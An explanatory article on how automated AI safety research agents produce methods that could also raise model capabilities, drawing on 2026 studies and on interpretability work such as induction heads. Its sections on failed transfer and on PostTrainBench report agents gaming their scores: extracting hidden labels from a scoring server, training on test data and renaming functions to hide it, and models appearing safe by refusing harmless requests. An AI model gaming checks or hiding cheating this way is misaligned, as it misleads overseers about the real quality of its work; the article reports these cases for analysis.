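# Capability-relevant discoveries made by automated safety research agents

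## What automated safety research agents are, and why safety findings can raise capabilities

An automated safety research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and analyses AI safety experiments with little human direction. AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm. A large part of it is alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. People did nearly all of this work until 2026, when teams of agents took over some of it. These agents now produce hundreds of training methods, ways of selecting data and ways of getting better answers from a model. Some of these results could also make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train and run, even though nobody was looking for that.

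Today's agents are language models that are allowed to use a computer for days. A person gives such an agent a goal, some code, some computing power and a score to raise. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its agents "automated alignment researchers" and published two studies of them in 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April) gave each of nine agents a sandbox (a sealed-off workspace), helper functions for training and running models, working versions of earlier methods, and a remote server that returned a score for every submission. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) used a briefing that named one failing to fix, such as flattery or deception, and allowed each method one graphics processor for about 30 minutes of training.

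The agent works on its own between the briefing and the score. It decides what to try, writes the code, trains the model, reads the result and starts again. Wen and colleagues first prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, but found that the agents did better without one.

The agent returns a method in the form of a program that someone else can run, along with the method's score, an account of what the agent found, and a log of everything it did. Chen and colleagues also had each agent describe its method in a short paper before training began, so that it could not fit the explanation to the result afterwards. All this helps a safety researcher check the work, and it is equally helpful to an engineer who wants to use the method for another purpose, although a method that works on one small model may well fail on a larger one.

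### From a plan in 2023 to working systems

On 5 July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new OpenAI team in *Introducing Superalignment*, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to that date. The team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on a vast scale to work out how to align systems much more intelligent than people.

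In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023) that the plan was to transfer tasks gradually. The system would take over whatever it did well, and people would concentrate on the rest. The large gains would come only near the end, because Leike estimated that the system would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to produce a hundred or a thousand times the research output.

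In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, distinguished pipeline automation, where an AI system carries out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, where it also comes up with what to try. He thought the systems of the time were ready for a good deal of pipeline automation but doubted that they were ready for more. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research* for using agents for experimental alignment research, where they could test and improve the methods people use to evaluate alignment research in general.

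Posts on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* show how quickly agents moved from one kind of automation to the other. In July 2025 the company's researchers reported on agents that audit other models for hidden goals. In October they released Petri, a tool in which agents invent test scenarios for other models, and in March 2026 they introduced A3, an agent that trains safety failures out of a model with minimal human help. The agents of April 2026 chose their own methods on an open research problem, which is research automation in Hobbhahn's sense. Smaller organisations run such agents too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* explains how Arcadia Impact's alignment team tracks its own automated runs and classifies their failures. In November the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) described using AI to speed up safety research as the AI labs' main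 alignment strategy.

### Why the two kinds of research overlap

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at tasks, or cheaper to train and run, rather than safer. For example, it might produce a training procedure that reaches the same accuracy with half the computing power. Capability spillover is a gain in ability or efficiency that results from safety research. For example, a project to make a model more truthful can also raise its accuracy on every subject.

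Most of the findings at issue come from post-training, elicitation and interpretability. Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, and it shapes the model's behaviour and skills. A developer might train a model on examples of polite disagreement so that it stops flattering users. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or light training to get a model to show abilities it already has, for instance by letting it reason in writing before it answers. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. A researcher might build a probe, a small classifier that checks the network's internal activity for signs that the model is about to misbehave.

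One method can combine several of these. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that in the August study, Claude used a technique from interpretability research, adjusting a model's internal activity while the model was writing so that it flattered less. Claude then used the less flattering answers as examples for post-training.

Safety and capabilities research are also hard to separate because the daily work is the same. Both kinds of researcher train models, edit datasets, build graders and compare scores. The overlap shows in how policy papers define "AI R&D". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) restricts the term to work that improves capabilities, while *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes safety research, yet both list nearly the same activities: forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running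 them and analysing the results.

A technique developed for one purpose can be useful for others, and language models that grade other models' output are a good example. Toner and colleagues report that developers use these graders at massive scale to filter training data, to train for safety and to mark solutions to problems. A better grader for one of these jobs is probably better for the other two. Methods for choosing training data can also be useful beyond their original purpose. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found scores each training example by how well its label fits the patterns inside the model, then discards the worse half. The agents were looking for a way to train a strong model under a weak supervisor, a stand-in for people overseeing AI systems more intelligent than themselves. But the method needs only a model and a set of unreliable labels, which developers of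 every sort have.

In 2023, Leike divided alignment research tasks into two buckets. The first is ordinary engineering, such as implementing and running experiments and looking at the results, which you would also do "if you were just trying to make AI systems be more capable". The second consists of questions specific to alignment, such as which experiments would help people oversee AI systems. Leike expected the wider field to automate the first bucket anyway, and wanted safety teams to work on automating the second.

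So far the agents have mostly drawn on the first. They suit what Carlsmith and frmsaul call "number-go-up" tasks, which have a numerical result that anyone can check, and Anthropic's researchers picked their April problem for that property. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, acknowledges that most alignment problems are not nearly so neat, and that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often has to deal with "fuzzier" questions. If so, the safety research that agents can do today is the part most like capabilities research, and it would probably produce more spillover than safety research as a whole. This is an inference that neither Anthropic study set out to test.

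### Capability externalities

The literature usually calls spillover a "capabilities externality", borrowing the economists' word for a side effect. The term goes back to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which gives the example of a researcher trying to raise model A's score on a safety measure. The researcher may produce model B, which scores better on safety but is otherwise no more capable, or model C, which scores better on both safety and general tasks. Model C's extra capability is the externality. The paper's examples of general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments.

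Model C is not necessarily more dangerous than model A, but the safety score alone is no longer enough to tell, since a more intelligent model may avoid more accidents and also do more damage. Truthfulness is one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples. A model can become more truthful because it is more accurate, because its confidence better matches its accuracy, or because it is more honest. Greater accuracy is a capability, so they recommend that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty. Writers usually cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as the precedent for safety work that raises capabilities. It trains a model toward the answers people prefer, and since people prefer smarter models, it tends to make the model more capable.

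Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure how a method affects both the safety goal and something that tracks general capability, such as reward in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. These measurements show whether the method improved the balance between safety and capability. They advise more cautious researchers to look for methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged. Such methods exist at least in anomaly detection, the task of noticing when an input is unlike the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this task, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that researchers can improve anomaly detection without much gain in classification accuracy.

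People disagree about how much spillover matters, though both sides start from the fact that far more effort goes into capabilities research than into safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that safety researchers don't need to add to capabilities research, while frmsaul concludes that whatever they add will probably make little difference. Much must depend on the finding, since a trick that capabilities teams would have found within weeks changes little, while one they had overlooked could change a good deal.

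Leike and Filan discussed the harder version of the worry, that a system good enough to do alignment research could also run experiments on computing efficiency, and its developer could use the results to train a much more capable model soon after. Leike replied that large training runs take months, that the easy efficiency gains may be running out, and that if automation helps both research communities equally, the smaller one, alignment, benefits more. The first point is about training a new model from scratch. It applies less to post-training methods like those of August 2026, which ran in half an hour on existing models. The last point assumes that automation helps both communities equally, but Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure.

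### What automation changes

Hendrycks and Mazeika were writing for people who finish one paper at a time and can stop to think about its side effects, and they supplied a form for doing so, the X-Risk Sheet. Agents produce many more results for each person available to read them. Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods and acknowledge that this is far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Hobbhahn had predicted that people would face thousands of proposals and have little time to understand any of them before making a decision.

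Fewer people may also read the agents' work. Chan and colleagues note that companies may employ fewer human researchers as automation proceeds, and that those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code that lets them spot errors. Toner and colleagues expect fewer human-readable results and less time to read them. Automation could instead give researchers more time for review by freeing them from writing code, but Chan and colleagues add that researchers might spend that time advancing capabilities. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that errors will be harder to find in agents' work than in people's, and that results from agents with shared weights and training data will be less independent than they look.

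These writers are mostly concerned with mistakes and loss of control, and treat spillover as a side issue at best. But their worry also applies to spillover, because a reviewer who lacks the time to check whether a method works won't have time to ask what else it might be used for.

Agents do, however, keep better records than human researchers, who tend to publish what worked and leave out the rest. Wen and colleagues observe that agents log every negative result and dead end by default, and Chan and colleagues list such logs among the reasons AI work is easier to audit than human work. An auditor could use them to check when an agent first found a particular efficiency gain.

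Anyone with access to the logs could use them. Wen and colleagues propose using them as training data for later agents and as a searchable record, so that the next researcher doesn't repeat the same failures. Safety and capabilities research involve much of the same work, so logs that improve a safety researcher would probably improve a capabilities researcher too. A method that failed as a safety measure may still be useful to a capabilities team. The August logs would help such a team find it, because the evaluator tested every submitted method on general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following as well as on safety.

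### The path of a finding

From the experiment to its consequences, a finding can pass through these steps:

1. An agent runs an experiment and records a result, which may be a training method, a fact about a model's internals or a way of eliciting more from it.
2. Someone measures how much the result adds to capabilities.
3. The developer steers later experiments away from work that would mainly add to capabilities.
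4. A person or a program performs triage, sorting findings by capability relevance to decide which need review and how researchers may share them.
5. Whoever holds the decision rights, the formal power over a finding, chooses to publish it, withhold it or use it.
6. If the choice is to withhold, the developer attempts containment, which means keeping the finding from people and systems that would use it for capabilities research.
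7. If the choice is to use it, the finding goes into the company's own models, and computing power set aside for safety has paid for a gain in capability.

Existing systems do not follow this order. In the August study, a monitoring program checked each method's code for cheating before training, but not for capability gains. Once the evaluator had scored a method, the result and code went straight to a shared forum, where other agents could build on the method in their next attempt. By the time a person read about a method, other agents might have extended it several times.

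## How safety experiments run by agents produce training methods others can use

In Anthropic's two 2026 studies, an experiment usually produced a program that trains a model. In April the agents worked on a fairly abstract problem, how to learn from an unreliable supervisor, and in August they worked on ten specific faults in chatbots. Several of the resulting programs contain nothing specific to safety. How useful they are to other people depends on how well they work outside the experiment, and the results on that are mixed.

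### Learning from a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A small model, the teacher, labels some training data and gets many of the labels wrong. A larger model, the student, must learn from those labels and perform about as well as if they were all correct. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both open models from Alibaba. The student has about eight times as many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Both models are tiny by current standards, which kept each training run under two hours.

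In the main experiment, the models had to compare two chatbot answers to the same request and pick the one people preferred. Wen and colleagues held back two other tasks, checking maths solutions and computer code, to test later whether the methods would transfer.

The score was performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

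The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 points. A student that reaches 64.6% on the teacher's labels has recovered 4.6 of those points, for a PGR of 0.23. One that reaches 79.4% has recovered 19.4 points, for a PGR of 0.97.

The percentages in this example are invented, but the two PGRs are the study's main result. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days and a combined 800 hours of work. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison was uneven in one respect, because the researchers were adapting known methods while the agents could invent their own.

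A PGR of 0.97 means correct labels had become almost unnecessary for this task. These labels are expensive, especially when an expert has to write them, so any developer would be interested in a method that doesn't need them.

### Correcting labels and choosing data

Wen and colleagues published pseudocode for five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. These do not include the method that reached 0.97. Two of the agents' methods, EM Posterior and Overlap Density, start from the same bad labels. EM Posterior corrects the labels, while Overlap Density leaves them unchanged and discards half of the examples.

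EM Posterior (PGR 0.78) takes its name from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between guessing hidden facts and re-estimating the quantities that depend on them. It works like this:

1. The program shows the untrained student each pair of answers in several wordings and in both orders. Three wordings and two orders give six readings. Each reading is a number for how strongly the student leans towards answer A or answer B.
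2. For each pair, the program notes how confident the teacher was, which way the student leaned on average, how much its leaning varied between readings, and whether teacher and student agreed.
3. From these notes it estimates how often the teacher errs on pairs of that kind. It needs no correct labels for this, because it looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
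4. It combines the teacher's label, the estimated error rates and the student's leaning by Bayes' rule, which gives a probability that A is the better answer.
5. It trains the student on these probabilities, uses the trained student's predictions to estimate the teacher's error rates again, and recalculates the probabilities. It does this twice.

In a made-up example of step 4, the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher has chosen B. On pairs like this, the teacher chooses B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The weight for A is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the weight for B is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so A still has a 54% chance of being better. The student then trains on a nearly even label instead of the teacher's firm "B", which is probably wrong. If the teacher chose B equally often whichever answer was better, its choice would carry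 no information and the probability would stay at 70%.

Overlap Density (PGR 0.75) begins by running every training example through the untrained student and saving its internal representation of each one, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar examples. The program then gives each example four scores. An example scores higher if a simple classifier fitted on other examples can predict its label from the representation, if its nearest neighbours have the same label, if it has many close neighbours, and if the teacher's confidence in the label was close to 89%. The program puts the four scores on a common scale, adds them up with different weights, and keeps the higher-scoring half of the examples, balanced between the two labels. The student trains on that half with the teacher's labels unchanged. Wen and colleagues call this method "alien", though they describe most of the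 agents' ideas as simple and intuitive.

EM Posterior is as easy to reuse as Overlap Density because both need only a model and some unreliable labels. Those labels could just as well record whether a proof is valid or a program runs. A capabilities team could use EM Posterior to repair labels from hurried contractors, users or automatic graders. It could use Overlap Density to shrink a training set, which would also make training cheaper. Even the three tasks in the study would suit a developer who needs graders for chat answers, maths solutions or code.

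Two more published methods are just as general. One trains the student first on the half of the data where the teacher was most confident, then on all the data at half the learning rate (PGR 0.68). Another measures how much the student learns from each example and softens the labels of the examples it learns least from (PGR 0.62). The method that scored 0.93 starts with an interpretability technique that searches inside the network for a direction separating true from false. It then favours versions of the student that give the same verdict when the two answers are swapped.

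The argument so far rests on how the methods are built. Wen and colleagues did not set out to make a model more capable, though one of their tests came close to that.

### Failed transfer and false scores

That test used EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4.0, a commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about which chat answers are more helpful. A product team might well train a model for helpfulness too. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited its judgements poorly by having it choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first.

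This was one test of one method, and a better attempt might succeed. But of the tests in the two Anthropic studies, it came closest to measuring spillover in a commercial model, and it showed none. The evidence on whether agents are discovering useful training methods therefore includes this 0.5 as well as the PGR of 0.78.

The smaller tests of transfer went better. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and applied them to maths and code, adjusting only the settings. The method with the highest score worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relies heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much worse on code.

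Some high scores had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On the maths task, agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On the code task, they grouped the solutions by which language model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often right. They also wrote tests and ran the code, which made both teacher and student unnecessary. Some agents trained the same model with many random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a training run, and then built on the one that happened to score best.

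In one trick, an agent extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether its PGR went up or down, which revealed the true label. Agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure of. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten across hundreds of hours.

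On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on test data from a different source, which is the usual safeguard. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. They used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on.

Claims of spillover need to pass the same checks because they rest on the same scores. A trick for guessing which model wrote a piece of code helps neither a capabilities team nor a safety team. But a poor score on a small model doesn't prove that a method is harmless. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on their small models, but they think such ideas might work on more capable ones.

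### Fixing ten alignment failures

For their August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that chatbot users could encounter. These include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, privacy violations and helping with harmful requests that a user has disguised. For each failure, they picked a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

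A run began with four "librarian" agents, which searched the literature and wrote a shared survey with a recipe for each method they found. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up the best one. After training and scoring, it started again with only a file of notes on what it had already tried.

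Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark the evaluator calculated a "closed fraction":

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and a perfect score is 1. On one hallucination benchmark the untrained model scored 0.577, so a method had to reach about 0.79 to close half the gap. The formula resembles PGR, but its target is harder to reach. The ceiling in PGR is the score a real model achieved with correct labels, whereas perhaps no model of this size can achieve a perfect score.

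The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. For closed fractions of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.08 and its cube root is 0.43, below the ordinary average of 0.5. If the 0.2 were 0, the score would be 0, so an agent couldn't neglect the hardest benchmark.

The precaution was necessary. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document that the model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). A capability gain on a single benchmark would be equally suspect.

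The results held up much better with several benchmarks at once. Anthropic reports on its web page about the study that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better in almost all of the Petri audits, which ran for up to five turns of conversation.

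The last improvements in leaderboard score may have been worth little. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard for two of the failures, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-leaderboard method 2.5 and the winning method 2.1. For deception, the scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7, in the same order. These few audits only hint that the most refined methods are not necessarily the most worth copying.

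Chen and colleagues also ran the search on two much larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents spent a week on each model, trying to fix ten failures together. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. Some submissions seemed far safer than the eventual winners but failed a check for refusing harmless requests, which is an easy way for a model to look safe.

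### How the agents compared with people

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked in the field for at least a year, had written a paper on one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

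However, the researchers only submitted a description of their idea for the team to implement, and never saw results or had a chance to improve it. The agents tried around 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. Their best score is also likely to be somewhat too high, because it was selected from so many noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and better incentives, might have had stronger ideas.

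Anthropic's chart for deception makes the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it was. It shows agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 85% is an average over the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average over the proposals of six researchers. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%. The best agent method and the best human proposal were also similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

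The agents' advantage was mainly that they could try many methods quickly, and most of what they tried was already in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. Language models rated the novelty of the winning methods on a scale of 1 to 100, giving 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. A capabilities team could have found most of these techniques in the same papers. The agents could be more original when they had to be. In two extra runs, they could train only methods that a judge found surprising. The winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, and these methods matched or beat the earlier winners on the benchmarks.

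### What another developer could take from the methods

Even familiar techniques can be useful to others once someone has worked out which combinations succeed and at what settings. Of the 1,601 methods, 63% included a safeguard for the model's general abilities. Some penalised the model for drifting too far from its original outputs, and others mixed ordinary instructions into the training data. Anyone who trains a finished model for a new purpose faces the same problem, because a model that learns one thing often gets worse at others. One agent working on sycophancy added an entry on preserving general abilities to the shared survey, with the learning rate and other settings needed to reproduce the technique.

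The rules also barred the agents from copying a stronger model. About three quarters of their methods used answers written by the model being trained. Chen and colleagues examined how this worked for sycophancy by restricting which training methods the agents could use. With only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, the agents closed at most 4.5% of the gap, even though they could construct any examples they liked. They closed 18.7% when they could also use self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% with no such restrictions.

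The unrestricted winner added a step, described earlier, that adjusted the frozen copy's internal activity to make it less flattering before the model learned to match it. In principle, a developer could use this recipe to strengthen any behaviour that can be adjusted the same way. It is less clear that the recipe could give a model new knowledge, since the frozen copy has none that the original lacks. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison once, on one failure and one small model, and describe it as a case study.

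### A small dataset for a frontier model

Because results from small open models may not matter to a company at the frontier, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. This early version had gone through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. The difference in strength was small, 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

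The agent had to fix all ten failures together and could create only training data, not new training methods. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset had around 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data, and closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri audits. The released version of Opus 4.8, after its full alignment training, closed 72%.

On its web page, Anthropic calls the solution "roughly 15,000 times more efficient than our production alignment procedure" but does not state whether the figure refers to examples, computing power or cost. If it refers to examples, the production procedure would have used about 36 million.

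In the paper, Chen and colleagues compare the 2,400 examples with the numbers other developers have published for their open models, and find that 2,400 is two to three orders of magnitude less data. Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers, about 125 times as many. Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons, almost 600 times as many. No such published numbers support the figure of 15,000, so the paper's comparison is safer to cite.

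Neither figure includes the search that produced the 2,400 examples, which involved training and auditing a frontier model more than 50 times. The agent also worked on ten failures that it knew about in advance, and it was scored by the same kind of audit whose results it had been trying to improve. A production procedure has to handle many more kinds of behaviour. Chen and colleagues warn that the result does not directly apply to alignment overall, and they did not test whether the gains would survive later reinforcement learning on other tasks.

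There are reasons to doubt that a few thousand examples could also teach a model mathematics or programming, which would be a very valuable spillover. A model that lies under pressure can usually give the true answer, so training only has to change which of two available answers it gives. When choosing models for the main experiments, Chen and colleagues ruled out benchmarks on which the untrained model scored close to zero, because the model might lack the ability being tested. The student model in the April study probably also had much of the knowledge it needed, and the weak labels only had to bring it out. Neither study therefore shows that agents can teach models new skills with so little data.

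### The same work with capability as the goal

Better evidence comes from agents that try to raise capability directly. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a base model (one with little or no post-training) and one benchmark on which to improve it. The agent had ten hours, one graphics processor and internet access, but no starter code or data. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered maths, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correct instructions for other software).

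The work was much the same as in Anthropic's August study. The agents looked for data, wrote training scripts, checked the score and tried again. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, as did 56% of the August methods. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started training a model on 203,178 programming examples and ran out of time. It cut the set to 20,000 and later settled on 30,000. By the end, the model's score on a programming benchmark rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

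Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the April agents, did best overall. The models it trained averaged 23.2%, against 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the versions their own developers had trained. Most of the progress was in a few areas. Opus 4.6 raised the average from 1.5% to 75.9% in function calling, but only from 1.7% to 5.0% in competition maths. On graduate-level science questions it reached 25.5%, where guessing would give 25%.

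Rank and colleagues argue that base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, not because they lack the knowledge, and that a little fine-tuning can fix this. They expect an agent to reach around 30% this way fairly easily. They think matching the developers' own versions would probably require reinforcement learning, a stronger model to learn from or a new method. Their data fit this explanation. The base models averaged 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of what the agents achieved was already within the models' reach. A little fine-tuning seems much better at bringing out abilities a model already has than at adding new ones.

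Agents can train a small model to outperform the developer's own version on a narrow task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an agent from OpenAI, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own trained version scored 67%. On another small model, SmolLM3-3B, an agent reached 91%, against 84% for the official version, even though the developer had specifically trained that model to use tools. The agents had an easier job because they were training for a single benchmark, while the developers wanted a model that is good at many things. However, the agents had far less computing power.

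Cheating complicates these results, as it did the April ones. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test data, which the dataset's publishers had named "train". Opus 4.6 was caught using test material in 12 of its 84 runs, and in one case had renamed functions to hide it. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for cheating and replaced the score of any flagged run with the untrained model's score, but they acknowledge that it may have missed some cases.

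The scores are from March 2026 and are probably out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, so the best result more than doubled within about six months. Anthropic has released the code for its August system so that other developers can align their own models with it. The agents in that system work towards whichever benchmarks are in their briefing, so a developer could probably replace the tests for deception with tests for programming without changing much else.

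## Interpretability findings reused to make models faster or more capable

The agents' training methods are programs that other developers can run. An interpretability finding is more often a fact about a network, for example that one of its parts copies words from earlier in the text. Developers have to do more work to use that fact to make a model faster or more capable.

There are several ways to do that work. Engineers can design a new architecture, the arrangement of a network's layers, around a mechanism that interpretability researchers have found. They can remove parts of a network that do nothing useful. They can use a signal from inside the network as a reward in training or as a filter for training data. They can also steer the model, which means changing its internal activity while it runs. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability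 research?*, add a less direct route. A tool that reliably detects whether a network has learned a concept would let engineers fine-tune the network faster. (Lawrence Chan is not the Chan of *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.)

In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan knew of only two capabilities papers whose core motivation came from interpretability. Both cited the same discovery, induction heads.

### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

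Most language models are transformers, which compare each token (a word or piece of a word) with all the tokens before it. This comparison, called attention, takes a lot of computation on long texts because the amount grows with the square of the length. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Marie Curie and the word "Marie" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Curie". The researchers argued that this ability accounts for most of what a transformer can learn from examples in its prompt.

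*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the discovery of induction heads to improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. A state space model updates a running summary of the text at each token, so the computation it needs grows almost in proportion to the text's length. These models were worse at language than transformers, and Fu and colleagues used two artificial tasks to investigate why. In the induction head task, a model has to recall the token that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and has to answer "2" when "a" appears again.

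Two older state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer called H3 that could do both tasks. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models on the tasks and the perplexity on web text of larger models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
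|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

The H3 layer computes

$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

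where *Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformed copies of the input, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and each SSM is a small state space model. In the example above, the shift SSM remembers the previous token, so when "2" arrives the layer can check that "a" came just before it. The inner multiplication lets "2" through only if it did. The diagonal SSM then stores the "2", and the outer multiplication releases it when "a" appears again.

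Fu and colleagues credit the induction heads paper with the idea behind the tests, so interpretability helped them find what was missing. They built the fix from other work, taking the multiplications from linear attention (a variant of attention that needs less compute) and the diagonal SSM from earlier research on state space models. The fix cut the perplexity gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4.

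The paper's best-known gains depend less on induction heads. The version that beat the transformer was a hybrid with two ordinary attention layers. A hybrid built on the older Gated State Spaces design came within 0.2 points of it, even though that design alone had scored close to chance on the induction head task. The two attention layers probably supplied the missing ability in both hybrids. The hybrid H3 models also generated text 2.4 times faster than transformers, because state space models don't have to look back over the whole text. A separate algorithm for using graphics processors efficiently let Fu and colleagues train H3 four to eight times faster than attention on long sequences.

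*Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post from September 2023, describes Hyena, a successor to H3 that also drew on the induction heads paper. Lawrence Chan replied that, as far as he knew, no advance of this kind had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and that almost all attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping at scale. Three months later, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, a co-author of the H3 paper, published Mamba, a state space architecture that built on H3. Companies including Nvidia and IBM have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention, so this line of work did reach commercial models, although induction heads were only one influence on it.

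### Attention sinks, pruning and edited weights

Transformers often direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, called attention sinks, even when those tokens mean very little. A model that discards its oldest tokens to save memory on long texts tends to break down unless it keeps the sinks. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that the study of attention sinks and of unusually large internal values has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Potts grants that much of this work was ad hoc analysis, mixed with intuition and experiment, but still counts it as interpretability.

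Attention sinks are only loosely an example of spillover, since many of the people who studied them already wanted more efficient models. Hobbhahn and Chan treat better models as a possible side effect of interpretability, but Potts considers them a reason to do it and urges the field to look for methods with a clear path from analyzing models to improving them.

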